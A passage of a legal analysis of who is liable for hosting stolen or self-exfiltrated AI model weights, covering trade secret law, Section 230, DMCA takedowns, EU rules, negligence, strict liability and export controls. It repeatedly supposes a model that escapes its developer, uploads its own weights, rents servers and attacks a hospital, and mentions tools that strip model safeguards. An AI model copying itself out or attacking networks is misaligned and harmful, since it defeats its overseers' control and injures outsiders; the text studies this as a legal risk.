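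A reseller might also rent access to chips from several cloud companies and pass the access on to people who run stolen models. Mihai Paunescu, a Romanian, ran a similar business, renting servers from legitimate providers and letting criminals use them anonymously, according to The Record's *Gozi malware hacker sentenced to three years in US prison*. Bitdefender's *Romanian man gets three years in prison for bulletproof hosting* reports that he also moved their data between networks to avoid blocks. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit computer intrusion and was sentenced to three years in prison.

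The willing helper has the clearest purpose of the three, but a helper who deals only with an escaped model has no offender to aid or to shield afterwards. This changes once a second person is involved. Two people who agree to copy the model from one server to another can conspire with each other. Section 1832's requirement of an intended economic benefit could still protect volunteers who keep a model online purely out of sympathy. But a volunteer who sells the model's services to pay for the chips would put the others at risk if they knew and went along with it.

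## Legal protection for hosts and removal on notice

Several statutes protect companies from claims over files that their users store, so a host may avoid liability even if it would otherwise lose under the rules on trade secrets or on helping a wrongdoer. In the United States, this protection depends on the type of claim. A repository can ignore a trade secret notice more safely than a copyright notice, even though trade secret law probably protects model weights and copyright law probably doesn't.

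### Section 230

In 1996, Congress passed 47 U.S.C. § 230, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Section 230 forbids courts to treat the provider or user of an interactive computer service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Such services include any system that gives multiple users access to a server, so a model repository qualifies and a cloud company probably does too.

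Hosts keep this protection even after they receive a notice. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user had advertised T-shirts with offensive slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing and given Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, received death threats and complained repeatedly to AOL. A federal appeals court held that he couldn't sue AOL for acting too slowly. The judges reasoned that if every notice could make a host liable, hosts would delete whatever anyone complained about.

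Section 230 has an exception for federal criminal law, so prosecutors can still charge a repository with receiving a trade secret under the EEA. Appeals courts have held that this exception covers only prosecutions, so a developer can't use it in a private suit. Section 230 also doesn't "limit or expand" intellectual property law. But it overrides inconsistent state laws, including criminal ones, so it could block a California prosecution of a repository for receiving stolen property.

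### Trade secret suits against a repository

Section 230 does not protect hosts from intellectual property claims, but this exception seems not to cover claims under the DTSA. Lawyers usually count trade secrets as intellectual property, but section 2(g) of the DTSA provides that the Act "shall not be construed to be a law pertaining to intellectual property" for the purposes of other federal statutes, as Wilson Sonsini's *Are Trade Secret Takedowns Real or a Myth?* explains.

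A federal judge in Massachusetts reached that conclusion in *Craft Beer Stellar v. Glassdoor* (2018), according to Proskauer's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Claims Subject to CDA Section 230 Immunity* (2018). The owner of a beer shop franchise had sued Glassdoor, the website where employees review their employers, claiming that reviews on the site revealed confidential information. Glassdoor had taken down one review and later let a revised version appear. The judge treated both decisions as editorial choices about other people's content. Section 230 also barred the state claims for aiding and abetting and conspiracy, according to Libation Law Blog's *Why Glassdoor Wasn’t Liable for Craft Beer Cellar’s Reviews* (2018).

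In 2022 Wilson Sonsini knew of no other ruling on section 2(g), but expected courts to follow this one because the section's wording is clear. No appeals court seems to have decided the point since. If the ruling is right, the developer can't make a repository pay under the DTSA, even for copies it serves after receiving a well-supported letter.

Suing the uploader may not get the weights removed either. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer won a default judgment against a former client over reviews on Yelp, and the judge ordered Yelp to delete them. The California Supreme Court reversed the order against Yelp. Three of the seven justices relied on Section 230, and a fourth agreed with the result mainly because Yelp had had no chance to defend itself. An order against the uploader would therefore be less useful against a repository than against a cloud company that actively helps a customer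 disobey it.

State trade secret claims might survive, because section 2(g) applies only to the DTSA. Appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230's intellectual property exception covers state laws. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the Ninth Circuit limited the exception to federal laws, since a website would otherwise have to comply with many different state laws. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, disagreed. It let Karen Hepp, a television presenter, bring a state claim for commercial use of her image after a security camera photo of her appeared in online dating advertisements. The court didn't say whether trade secret claims would also qualify.

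A developer would therefore do better to sue under state law in the Third Circuit than in California. This will often be possible because many American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, which is in the Third Circuit. A federal court in Nevada, which is in the Ninth Circuit like California, had already blocked a trade secret claim under Florida law in 2013. The defendant ran a gambling message board and had allegedly rewarded users for reposting the claimant's betting analysis.

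A repository can also lose its protection by promising to remove material. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a Yahoo executive promised a woman that the company would remove fake profiles of her, but it didn't. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 didn't bar a claim based on that promise. A developer that delays going to court because a repository has agreed to delete the weights could make a similar claim.

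### Whether running a model is publishing

A repository displays files and lets people download them, which is close to ordinary publishing. Courts have protected online stores from claims about the software they offer. But in *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025), the Second Circuit expressly left open whether software is "information" under Section 230, according to Proskauer's *Two Notable Tech Law Decisions That Closed Out the Summer* (2025). The same doubt would apply to model weights.

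EZ Lynk sold a device and an app that let drivers install other companies' software, including programs that disabled emissions controls. The government alleged that EZ Lynk had let the makers of those programs preview its devices and that its staff had advised drivers on an online forum. The court refused to dismiss the case because EZ Lynk might have helped to create the unlawful software. A repository that automatically converts every upload to another format has done nothing comparable, since the conversion is unrelated to the theft. A repository that invited people to upload leaked models and helped them get the files working would be at much greater risk.

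Renting out chips is harder to describe as publishing. A developer suing the notified cloud company would object that it ran the weights, not that it showed them to anyone. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), the Ninth Circuit let a city punish holiday rental websites for taking bookings on unlicensed homes, because the rule concerned the bookings, not the listings. Keeping a customer's chips running looks more like taking a booking than publishing a listing.

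The cloud company could argue that the developer wants it to delete a customer's files, and that deciding what to delete is a publisher's job. This argument works better against a claim about storage than one about computation, but even for storage it is weakened by the fact that the files are private. Once notified, the company probably gets little help from Section 230 against a claim that it uses the weights, so its main defence is still that only the customer uses them.

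The reseller and the home user aren't publishing when they run a model for their own purposes. But Section 230 also protects users, and in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006) the Supreme Court of California applied it to a woman who reposted someone else's defamatory article. By the same reasoning, a person who reposts leaked weights from another website might be immune from a DTSA suit. Congress surely didn't intend this, and a court might look for a way around it.

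A repository may have trouble claiming legal protection when an escaped model uploads its own weights, because the information has to come from another "person or entity" that is at least partly responsible for creating or developing it. A model isn't a person and is probably not an entity. The repository could argue that the developer created the weights, but the developer never provided them.

In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a handyman had emailed a claim about stolen art to the operator of a museum security newsletter. The operator published it, and the handyman later said he had never meant it for publication. The Ninth Circuit said that the operator was protected if a reasonable person in his position would have thought the message was meant for publication online. An upload through a repository's ordinary form gives that impression, whether a thief or a model filled it in, so a court that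 follows *Batzel* would probably protect the repository.

### Copyright notices

Copyright is one of the laws that Section 230 doesn't affect. Section 512 of the Copyright Act, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), offers hosts a conditional safe harbour. To qualify, a host that knows of the infringement, or of facts that make it obvious, must promptly remove the material. A host that can control the infringing activity must not profit directly from it. Hosts also need a registered agent to receive notices and a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. They don't have to monitor what their users upload.

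After receiving a proper notice, the host removes the material and tells the user. The user can send a counter-notice, and GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* says the company will restore the material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner sues. A thief is unlikely to send a counter-notice, because it must include the user's name and address, a statement under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, and consent to a federal court's jurisdiction. The owner can also subpoena the host for the uploader's identity without first filing a lawsuit.

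Since *Cox v. Sony*, a host might not be liable for its users' infringement even if it ignores a notice. But Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* advises most hosts to keep following the notice-and-removal procedure, because doing so also protects them against claims that they copied or distributed the work themselves.

### Copyright in weights

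The procedure is meant for copyrighted works, and weights probably aren't copyrighted. In Stephen Thaler's case about an AI-generated picture, the federal appeals court in Washington held that copyright covers only works that a human originally created. Thaler asked the Supreme Court to hear an appeal, but it refused, according to NYSBA's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*. Thaler had named his machine as the only author, so the case didn't settle how much a human must contribute.

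*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that weights fail the human authorship test because an automated process sets billions of numbers that no person chooses individually. The Copyright Office compares someone who prompts an image generator to a customer giving instructions to an artist, and a developer who picks the training data and methods may be in much the same position. Weights are also functional, and copyright doesn't cover methods of operation, even when a human creates them.

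Developers can argue that weights are protected by copyright even though training produces them automatically. A camera also records an image automatically, but in 1884 the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had arranged the pose, costume and lighting. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether a developer's choices of data, algorithms and parameters are enough for copyright. One difference is that a photographer can picture the result in advance, while nobody can predict individual weights. Developers might also compare weights to object code, which a compiler produces automatically, but that comparison seems weaker because object code translates what a programmer wrote.

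Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) reports that no American decision had squarely established copyright in weights by mid-2026, and that weights are unlikely to qualify. The programs and documentation that accompany the weights may well be copyrighted, but removing only those files would achieve little, because new software to run a model is usually easy to write.

Writers and musicians may have a better claim to parts of a model than its developer does, because weights can contain passages memorised from the training data. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics. The same month, the High Court in London held that the weights of Stability AI's image model were not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. A developer has good reason not to argue that its weights contain protected text, since AI companies usually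 deny this when authors sue them.

One rule in British law favours developers by giving the copyright in a work with no human author to whoever made the arrangements for creating it, although the government has consulted on abolishing this protection. The EU has a separate right in databases, but Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* casts doubt on whether weights are arranged systematically enough to qualify. The right is also meant to protect investment in collecting existing material, but training creates the weights.

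### The LLaMA leak

Meta sent copyright notices after its LLaMA models leaked in March 2023. Its licence for researchers had barred commercial use. A 4chan user called llamanon posted a link to a torrent, which lets people download a large file in pieces from one another's computers. The torrent contained the smallest and largest of the four models, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks*. Somebody then proposed adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub to "save bandwidth".

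Users soon put copies of the leaked LLaMA weights on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta asked for their removal, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive cautioned against uploading the weights.

On 20 March 2023, a contractor for Meta sent GitHub a notice (Meta, 2023) about llama-dl, a project that contained a script for downloading the LLaMA weights but not the weights themselves. The contractor identified the protected work only as LLaMA, without distinguishing the weights from the code, and stated that most of the project's forks (copies made by other users) were infringing. GitHub therefore applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network.

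After the removal, the user sent a counter-notice arguing that the material didn't qualify for copyright, and GitHub restored the material, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*. Meta eventually gave up on takedowns as the copies multiplied and more people disputed its notices, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. It doesn't appear to have sued. A lawsuit could have produced a ruling that weights aren't copyrighted, and Meta had less to protect after it released the next version, Llama 2, to the public in July.

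Meta's takedown notices did not affect the torrents, and CyberScoop found the model easy to download from several of them. In June the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) asked Meta for copies of the notices and criticised the "seemingly minimal protections" on the original release. The notices may have delayed some people who relied on GitHub, but Meta did not regain control of the model.

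### Later notices and wrongful removals

In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive responded to a leak of one of the company's models by suggesting on the Hugging Face page that the uploader credit the company. Mistral didn't demand the model's removal. More recently, according to Techyon's *Heretic Has Been Served a Legal Notice by Meta Inc*, the Heretic project, which makes a tool for removing models' safeguards, deleted its modified Llama models after receiving a legal notice on Meta's behalf. The project's response shows that a notice can get models removed without a court deciding whether the sender owns the weights.

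On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. The leak included no model weights. Anthropic's takedown notice affected about 8,100 repositories on GitHub, including legitimate copies of code Anthropic had released on purpose. The company called this an accident and withdrew most of the notice, according to Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Counters Massive Code Leak With 8,000 Copyright Takedowns*. Heise's *Claude Code Leak* reports that copies of the leaked code kept spreading anyway.

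In November 2026, a notice about four files in a program for video game players affected more than 100,000 repositories (Van der Sar, *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub*). A notice about one model might similarly remove many lawful ones, because hobbyists often build on each other's weights.

A person who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a DMCA notice has to pay for the damage it causes. But in *Lenz v. Universal* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a sender needs only a sincere belief that the material is infringing. A developer that sincerely believes its weights are copyrighted is therefore unlikely to be liable, even if it is wrong.

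Developers can also combine copyright and trade secret claims in one notice. In December 2021 the makers of the game *ARK* sent Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, a notice saying that a rival game contained their stolen code. Valve removed the rival game, and in January 2022 a federal judge refused to order the notice withdrawn while the lawsuit continued. Valve may have acted because of the copyright claim alone.

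### The European rules

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 has one hosting exemption for almost every kind of illegal material, including infringing files and unlawfully disclosed trade secrets. Under Article 6, a host isn't liable for what a user stores if it doesn't actually know that the material is illegal. To avoid damages, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it gains such knowledge or awareness, it must promptly remove the material or block access to it. A court can order removal even if the exemption protects the host from liability.

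| Rule | Claims it covers | Effect of a well-supported notice |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | Most civil claims that treat the host as the publisher of a user's material, probably including DTSA claims | The protection continues |
| Section 512 | Copyright infringement | The host must remove the material promptly to keep its protection |
| Digital Services Act, Article 6 | Almost all civil and criminal liability for material stored by users | The host must act promptly once it knows the material is illegal |

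If a letter makes the illegality clear, a repository may therefore have to act on it in France but not in California. A host that loses the exemption isn't automatically liable, because the developer must still prove its claim under trade secret law or another law.

Article 8 prohibits governments from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store or to search actively for signs of illegal activity. A cloud provider that doesn't know it is hosting stolen weights therefore doesn't have to scan its customers' disks for them. If it chooses to scan in good faith, Article 7 says it doesn't lose the exemption just for scanning, but it must act on what it finds. A host that removes something must normally give the user its reasons. Online platforms, except small ones, must also temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently send obviously unfounded ones.

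The Act's preamble lists cloud computing as an example of hosting, but the exemption covers information that a user stores, and it is less certain to cover running the weights. The Act also defines a user as a natural or legal person. If a self-exfiltrated model rented the server itself, the developer could argue that no user stored the weights, so the exemption doesn't protect the host. Britain has kept a similar hosting exemption from an earlier EU directive.

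### Removal under a host's own policy

Hosts can also remove a model because it breaks their own rules, without deciding whether anyone stole it. Section 230 protects a host that in good faith restricts material it considers objectionable. A cloud company's contracts should still reserve the right to suspend accounts, because courts don't always accept Section 230 as a defense when a host breaks a promise.

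Repositories can apply such policies quickly but unevenly. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or write malicious code. In early October 2026 it removed a version of the open model GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for "offensive cyber" use, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Other models with similar descriptions stayed up, and the company didn't answer questions about why. A developer can't count on a repository's policy to get its stolen model removed, but reporting the model as dangerous may get a faster answer than making a copyright claim.

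### File sharing without a central host

Nobody can take down a torrent by writing to a single company, because the file is stored on the computers of the people sharing it, called seeders, and not on any website that lists the link. File-sharing programs normally upload pieces of a file to others while they download it, so a home user who gets stolen weights this way may be disclosing a trade secret as well as acquiring one.

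By default, seeders' internet addresses are visible to others on the network, so a developer can join and record them, as the record labels' contractors did in the *Cox* case. It can then sue the seeders as unnamed defendants and ask the court to order their internet providers to identify them. This takes months, and some seeders will be abroad or will have hidden their addresses.

Pirate Face, a website that makes torrents of openly published models from Hugging Face, promises links that "can never be taken down". Its models are supposed to be free to share, but the same method works for stolen ones. However, large files are harder to keep available. The site appeared to show one seeder for the 765-gigabyte DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and seven for a 91-megabyte model. A stolen frontier model would probably attract more seeders than an open one that people can still download from Hugging Face.

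## Harm that a hosted model does to outsiders

A hosted model can also harm people unconnected to its developer. Suppose the cloud company leaves the stolen model running for 48 hours after receiving the developer's letter. In that time, the model breaks into a hospital's network and disables its systems, at a cost of $10 million.

The hospital doesn't own the weights, so it has no trade secret claim. It would probably sue the cloud company for negligence under state law. It would have to prove that the company owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of loss that courts compensate. Section 230 might not protect the company, because the hospital's complaint concerns an attack from the company's machines, not anything it published.

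### Duty and breach

According to Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs other than breach of contract) that clearly applies to AI developers today. It covers any activity that poses a foreseeable risk of injury. According to an article in Lawfare, developers owe a duty of care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk, and they can breach it by storing a system carelessly. This reasoning isn't specific to developers, so a host could owe the same duty.

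The cloud company would reply that it only failed to stop somebody else. American courts seldom require one person to control another, and they also protect ordinary commerce. Ramakrishnan quotes the Restatement (Third) of Torts, which reports that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers hold valid driving licences. By the same reasoning, a cloud company with no warning probably has no duty to screen its customers for stolen models.

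After the letter, the company is more like a car rental firm that gives the keys to a customer it knows is drunk, which courts call negligent entrustment. The attack also ran on the company's own machines, so the company did more than stand by. A court could still decide that routine chip rental creates no duty to strangers, but that argument is much weaker once the company knows which account is the problem.

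To decide whether the company was careless, a court could use Judge Learned Hand's formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. At $2 an hour each, sixteen H100s earn the company $1,536 in 48 hours. If this lost revenue were the only cost of pausing the account for that long, the company should pause it whenever the chance of $10 million in harm is above about 1 in 6,500.

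But the letter could be wrong. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the customer is an honest business, which would lose $50,000 from a pause. The expected cost of pausing rises to $26,536, and the company should pause only if the chance of the loss is above about 1 in 380. Juries don't calculate this precisely, and they would also consider cheaper precautions, such as cutting the machines' outgoing connections while the company tested the files. Taking 48 hours looks slow if the letter included a hash that takes minutes to check, but it may be reasonable if the letter included no evidence.

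### Foreseeability and intervening acts

The contents of the letter also affect what the company could foresee. A letter that says only that the weights are stolen warns the company of a loss to the developer, but not of an attack on a hospital. A court may treat a breach of a safety statute as negligence, but only if the statute is meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, and trade secret law isn't meant to prevent attacks on hospitals. The hospital's case is much stronger if the letter said that someone had removed the model's safeguards or that the account was already scanning other networks.

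If the customer ordered the attack, the company could argue that this deliberate crime was the real cause of the harm. In *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate for the think tank LawAI, Arnold (2023) warned that courts may treat malicious acts as intervening causes that relieve everyone earlier in the causal chain of liability. Many courts now reject that defence if the crime is the very risk that made the defendant's conduct careless. A company that had read about the scanning would struggle to argue that the break-in was unexpected.

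If the model chose the hospital on its own, no human crime came between the company and the harm. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that the later acts of a high-risk AI don't break the chain of causation from its developer, because they are the risk the developer created. The same could be true of a host that knowingly runs one. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that people can't always foresee what an autonomous agent will do, but predicts that negligence claims will become easier as the dangers become better known. Since the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, few cloud companies could claim never to have heard of a model attacking strangers. In California, section 1714.46 also prevents anyone who used or modified the model from using its autonomy as a defense, though a cloud company may have done neither.

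The hospital must also show that the delay made a difference. If the model attacked two hours after the letter arrived, even a careful company might not have stopped it. If it attacked in the 40th hour, the hospital has a good case, unless the customer had another copy ready on a different cloud. According to Ramakrishnan, courts often require less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after taking double the maximum dose of a drug on a hospital's instructions. A federal appeals court said that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it.

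### Purely financial loss

Even if the hospital proved all this, it could still lose, because courts in negligence cases generally refuse damages for a financial loss that doesn't result from injury to the claimant's body or property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near Los Angeles had lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of residents from their homes. The California Supreme Court rejected their claims, partly because it saw no sensible way to limit which businesses could sue over lost trade.

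If the model damaged the software controlling the hospital's scanners so badly that the scanners needed replacing, the hospital has suffered property damage and can usually claim the resulting loss of income. If the model only locked staff out of patient records for a week, the company will say the whole $10 million is financial loss. Courts disagree about whether corrupted data counts as damaged property. A patient harmed by delayed treatment doesn't face this obstacle, because the injury is physical.

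Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty of care to financial loss when a model behaves much like a human criminal, for example by defrauding a consumer. Hacking a hospital would seem to qualify. The proposal covers developers, but its reasoning would also apply to a host that kept a model running after a warning. No court seems to have adopted it for developers or hosts.

### Strict liability

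Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under the Restatement (Third), an activity qualifies if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it isn't in common use.

The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), argues that courts should hold developers of frontier AI strictly liable, as they do people who carry out blasting or keep a tiger. Weil objects that negligence usually covers only how someone carries out an activity. After a car accident, a court considers whether the driver was texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk. A developer that runs all the standard safety tests could therefore escape liability for releasing a model that nobody knows how to make safe.

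In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil said that if one company trains a model, a second fine-tunes it and a third deploys it, the victim could potentially sue all three. Strict liability would apply only to companies whose own step was abnormally dangerous, and the rest would be judged under negligence. Weil didn't discuss hosts of stolen models, but on his approach the reseller, which deploys the model, could be strictly liable, while a company that only rents out chips would probably face a negligence claim.

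Weil also wants punitive damages for near misses, because no company could pay for the worst disasters. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people amounts to 100 expected deaths, and a court could award damages for that risk when the same model causes a smaller accident. Current law requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, so a host that ignored a detailed warning faces a greater risk of them than one that received no warning.

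Ramakrishnan reads negligence more broadly. Courts have said that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, even if it makes the drug carefully. A reseller that runs a model with no safeguards could be negligent for the same reason. Ramakrishnan also worries that strict liability would discourage developers from releasing models whose benefits go mostly to other people. That concern hardly applies to stolen weights, since the reseller has no right to release them.

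The Duke law professor Keith Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, goes further than Weil on hosts and suggests that a hosting provider and a model's user might both be strictly liable for the full harm. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for physical harm, so the hospital's strict liability claim might still fail. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, also supports strict liability, focusing on AI's creators. Arnold recommended that Congress consider strict liability for developers whose stolen models cause harm, and for developers and deployers whose models exfiltrate themselves. Arnold acknowledged that a developer could then avoid liability for theft by publishing its weights, because public weights can't be stolen.

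The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts are unlikely to take this approach without legislation if they consider AI socially useful. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting and deploying models may deserve a share if their choices contribute to the harm.

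### Keeping somebody else's animal

The rules on dangerous animals are a closer match for hosts, because they also apply to people who don't own the animal. Under the jury instructions in Illinois Courts' *Animals* (2003), the "owner or keeper" of a wild animal is strictly liable. According to Kansas Courts' *Carr v Vannoster*, anyone in Kansas who "possesses or harbors" a domestic animal is liable, even after taking the utmost care, if they know or have reason to know that the animal is abnormally dangerous.

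In *Trager v. Thor* (1994), the Supreme Court of Michigan held that a temporary caretaker of an animal isn't its keeper, and so isn't strictly liable for the harm it does. The defendant was minding his son's house when the family's sheepdog bit a neighbour's child. The court held that a keeper must have control similar to an owner's, including enough to judge the danger and decide whether the animal should stay in the community. The child's family could still sue the defendant for negligence, because there was evidence that he knew the dog had bitten a child before.

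The judges relied on an 1887 case in which someone had lured a dog away from its owner. The dog's keeper was the man who took it in, not the owner. The trial judge had told the jury to distinguish a dog that lives at a house from one that only visits. A willing helper who gives an escaped model a permanent server resembles the man who took in the dog, as do the reseller and the home user. The hijacked firm did not want the model there, so it is more like a household that a dog only visits.

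A cloud company is harder to classify. Until it receives the letter, it can't judge the danger and hasn't chosen to keep this model. Afterwards it can decide whether the model stays, which is part of the Michigan test, but it still doesn't direct what the model does. The caretaker in *Trager*, who faced only a negligence claim, seems the better comparison.

There are good reasons not to make every host strictly liable. Most cloud companies can't see what their customers run, and with confidential computing they can't find out. They could respond to strict liability only by raising prices for everyone or refusing customers who want privacy. It's also hard to say where the liability would stop, because the model needs electricity and a network connection as much as it needs chips. Limiting strict liability to hosts that knew of the danger would avoid most of these problems, but the rule would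 then differ little from negligence.

Strict liability might also lead hosts to keep fewer records. Ramakrishnan argues that it gives developers more reason to avoid creating evidence that their model caused an injury, and a host could respond by deleting its logs. Courts could discourage this by following *Acting with AI* (2026), which argues that missing evidence isn't neutral if the defendant controlled the logging.

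### Bills that would make developers liable

Two state bills would make developers liable without fault, though both would excuse them in some cases because of another party's conduct. The New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), bill A8833, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. The developer would be strictly liable to a non-user injured by the model through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a human adult did it. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), bill H8052, has a similar rule but no minimum size, and it treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as a developer.

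| | New York A8833 | Rhode Island H8052 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can end the developer's strict liability | The user, or an intermediary that modified the model | The same |
| What that person must have done | Intended the model's conduct, or been reasonably able to anticipate it | Intended the model's conduct, or caused it through negligence |
| Latest recorded step | In committee, 7 January 2026 | Sent to the House Judiciary Committee, 27 February 2026 |

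Neither bill appears to have become law. BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) shows the New York bill still in committee, and LegiPlex's *Rhode Island House Bill H8052* (2026) lists no action after the bill's introduction. An earlier Rhode Island bill died in June 2025. One of its sponsors said it was meant for cases in which an AI does something harmful "that the user never intended", according to What's Up Newp (2025).

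Neither bill mentions theft. If the customer told the model to attack the hospital, the developer wouldn't be strictly liable, assuming that a thief counts as a user. If the model acted on its own and nobody could have expected the attack, the developer would be liable even though the cloud company had ignored the developer's letter, because the cloud company never modified the model. If a reseller had fine-tuned the model with reasonable care but could have anticipated the attack, the developer wouldn't be strictly liable under the New York bill but would be under the Rhode Island bill. The Rhode Island bill would also treat the reseller as a developer.

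The industry group TechNet (2026) objected that H8052 would remove developers' incentive to invest in safety. That seems wrong, since a developer that pays for every injury saves money by preventing them. TechNet's complaint that developers can't control what others do with a model is fairer, although developers do control how well they guard the weights. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) argued that whoever controls a step should be responsible for it. Applied to hosting, that principle would make the cloud company responsible for its own delay.

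The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model state bill, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It expressly exempts independent companies that supply cloud hosting or storage, but leaves them open to negligence claims. Illinois lawmakers have considered a bill, SB 3444, that would instead protect developers from liability for similar disasters if they hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

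The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software and doesn't require proof of negligence. Only individuals can claim under it, so an injured patient could use it but the hospital couldn't. A developer has a defence if it never put the product on the market, which may be true of a stolen, unreleased model.

### Dividing the loss

Suppose a thief sold the weights to the cloud company's customer, who used them to attack the hospital, and that the hospital's loss qualifies for damages. A jury finds the thief 40% responsible, the customer 30%, the cloud company 20% for its delay and the developer 10% for poor security. The thief and the customer have disappeared.

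Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the hospital can collect the full damages from any one defendant, who can then seek contribution from the others. The last column of the table applies if the two solvent defendants split the missing shares in proportion to their fault.

| | Share of fault | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
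|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | 40% | Owes $4 million, pays nothing | Pays nothing |
| User | 30% | Owes $3 million, pays nothing | Pays nothing |
| Cloud company | 20% | $2 million | $6.67 million |
| Developer | 10% | $1 million | $3.33 million |
| Left for the hospital to bear | | $7 million | Nothing |

Weil told AXRP that most states use joint and several liability, but many have restricted it. In Texas, a defendant normally pays more than its share only if it is over 50% responsible, so the cloud company would owe $2 million. Under the Restatement (Third), a defendant at fault for failing to protect the victim from someone's intentional wrong must also pay the wrongdoer's share. If the company was negligent because it didn't stop the user's attack, it would owe $5 million.

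The developer's letter affects these percentages, because a developer that discovers the theft and warns the host within hours looks less blameworthy, and a host that ignores the warning looks more blameworthy. If the hospital had ignored a known flaw in its own network, the jury could also assign it a share of the fault, which in most states would reduce the damages it recovers.

If the model had escaped and acted on its own, there would be no thief or user to take 70% of the blame, and a court can't order a model to pay. The jury could then divide the whole $10 million between the developer and the cloud company, even in a state with several liability.

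## Export controls, sanctions and hosts in other countries

A thief may well run a stolen model outside the United States, where an American court has little power over the host. The US government has two tools that don't require the developer to sue. Export controls restrict what people may send abroad and what others may do with it afterwards. Sanctions bar Americans from doing business with named people and companies.

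### Storing an illegally exported item

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most American goods, software and technology, wherever they are. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them. Most of the rules concern exporters, but General Prohibition Ten covers almost anyone who handles an item later. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) forbids anyone to "remove, conceal, store, use, loan, dispose of, transport, forward, or otherwise service" an exported item while knowing of an export violation connected with it. Section 4819 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code contains much the same ban.

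This wording avoids two of the main problems a developer faces in holding a cloud company liable. Under trade secret law, a company that rents out chips can say that it never acquired or used the weights. It would have trouble denying that it stores them. There is also no need to show that the company joined in its customer's wrong, as the Supreme Court required in *Twitter v. Taamneh*. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a separate export rule also forbids a person to "permit" a violation.

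Knowledge under the EAR includes being aware of a high probability that a circumstance exists or will occur, and BIS can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts. A cloud company that received a detailed letter and ignored it could easily meet that test. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

BIS has already warned that merely using an item can break export rules. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that in May 2025 the agency issued guidance on applying General Prohibition Ten to advanced Chinese AI chips. The guidance named Huawei's Ascend chips and advised anyone dealing in such chips to check that the designer had permission to send its production technology to the factory, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*. So a company that never exported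 anything can get into trouble for running chips that were produced or exported illegally. Theft alone doesn't break export rules, so the same reasoning would apply to stolen weights only if exporting them needed a licence that the thief didn't have.

### Whether weights need a licence

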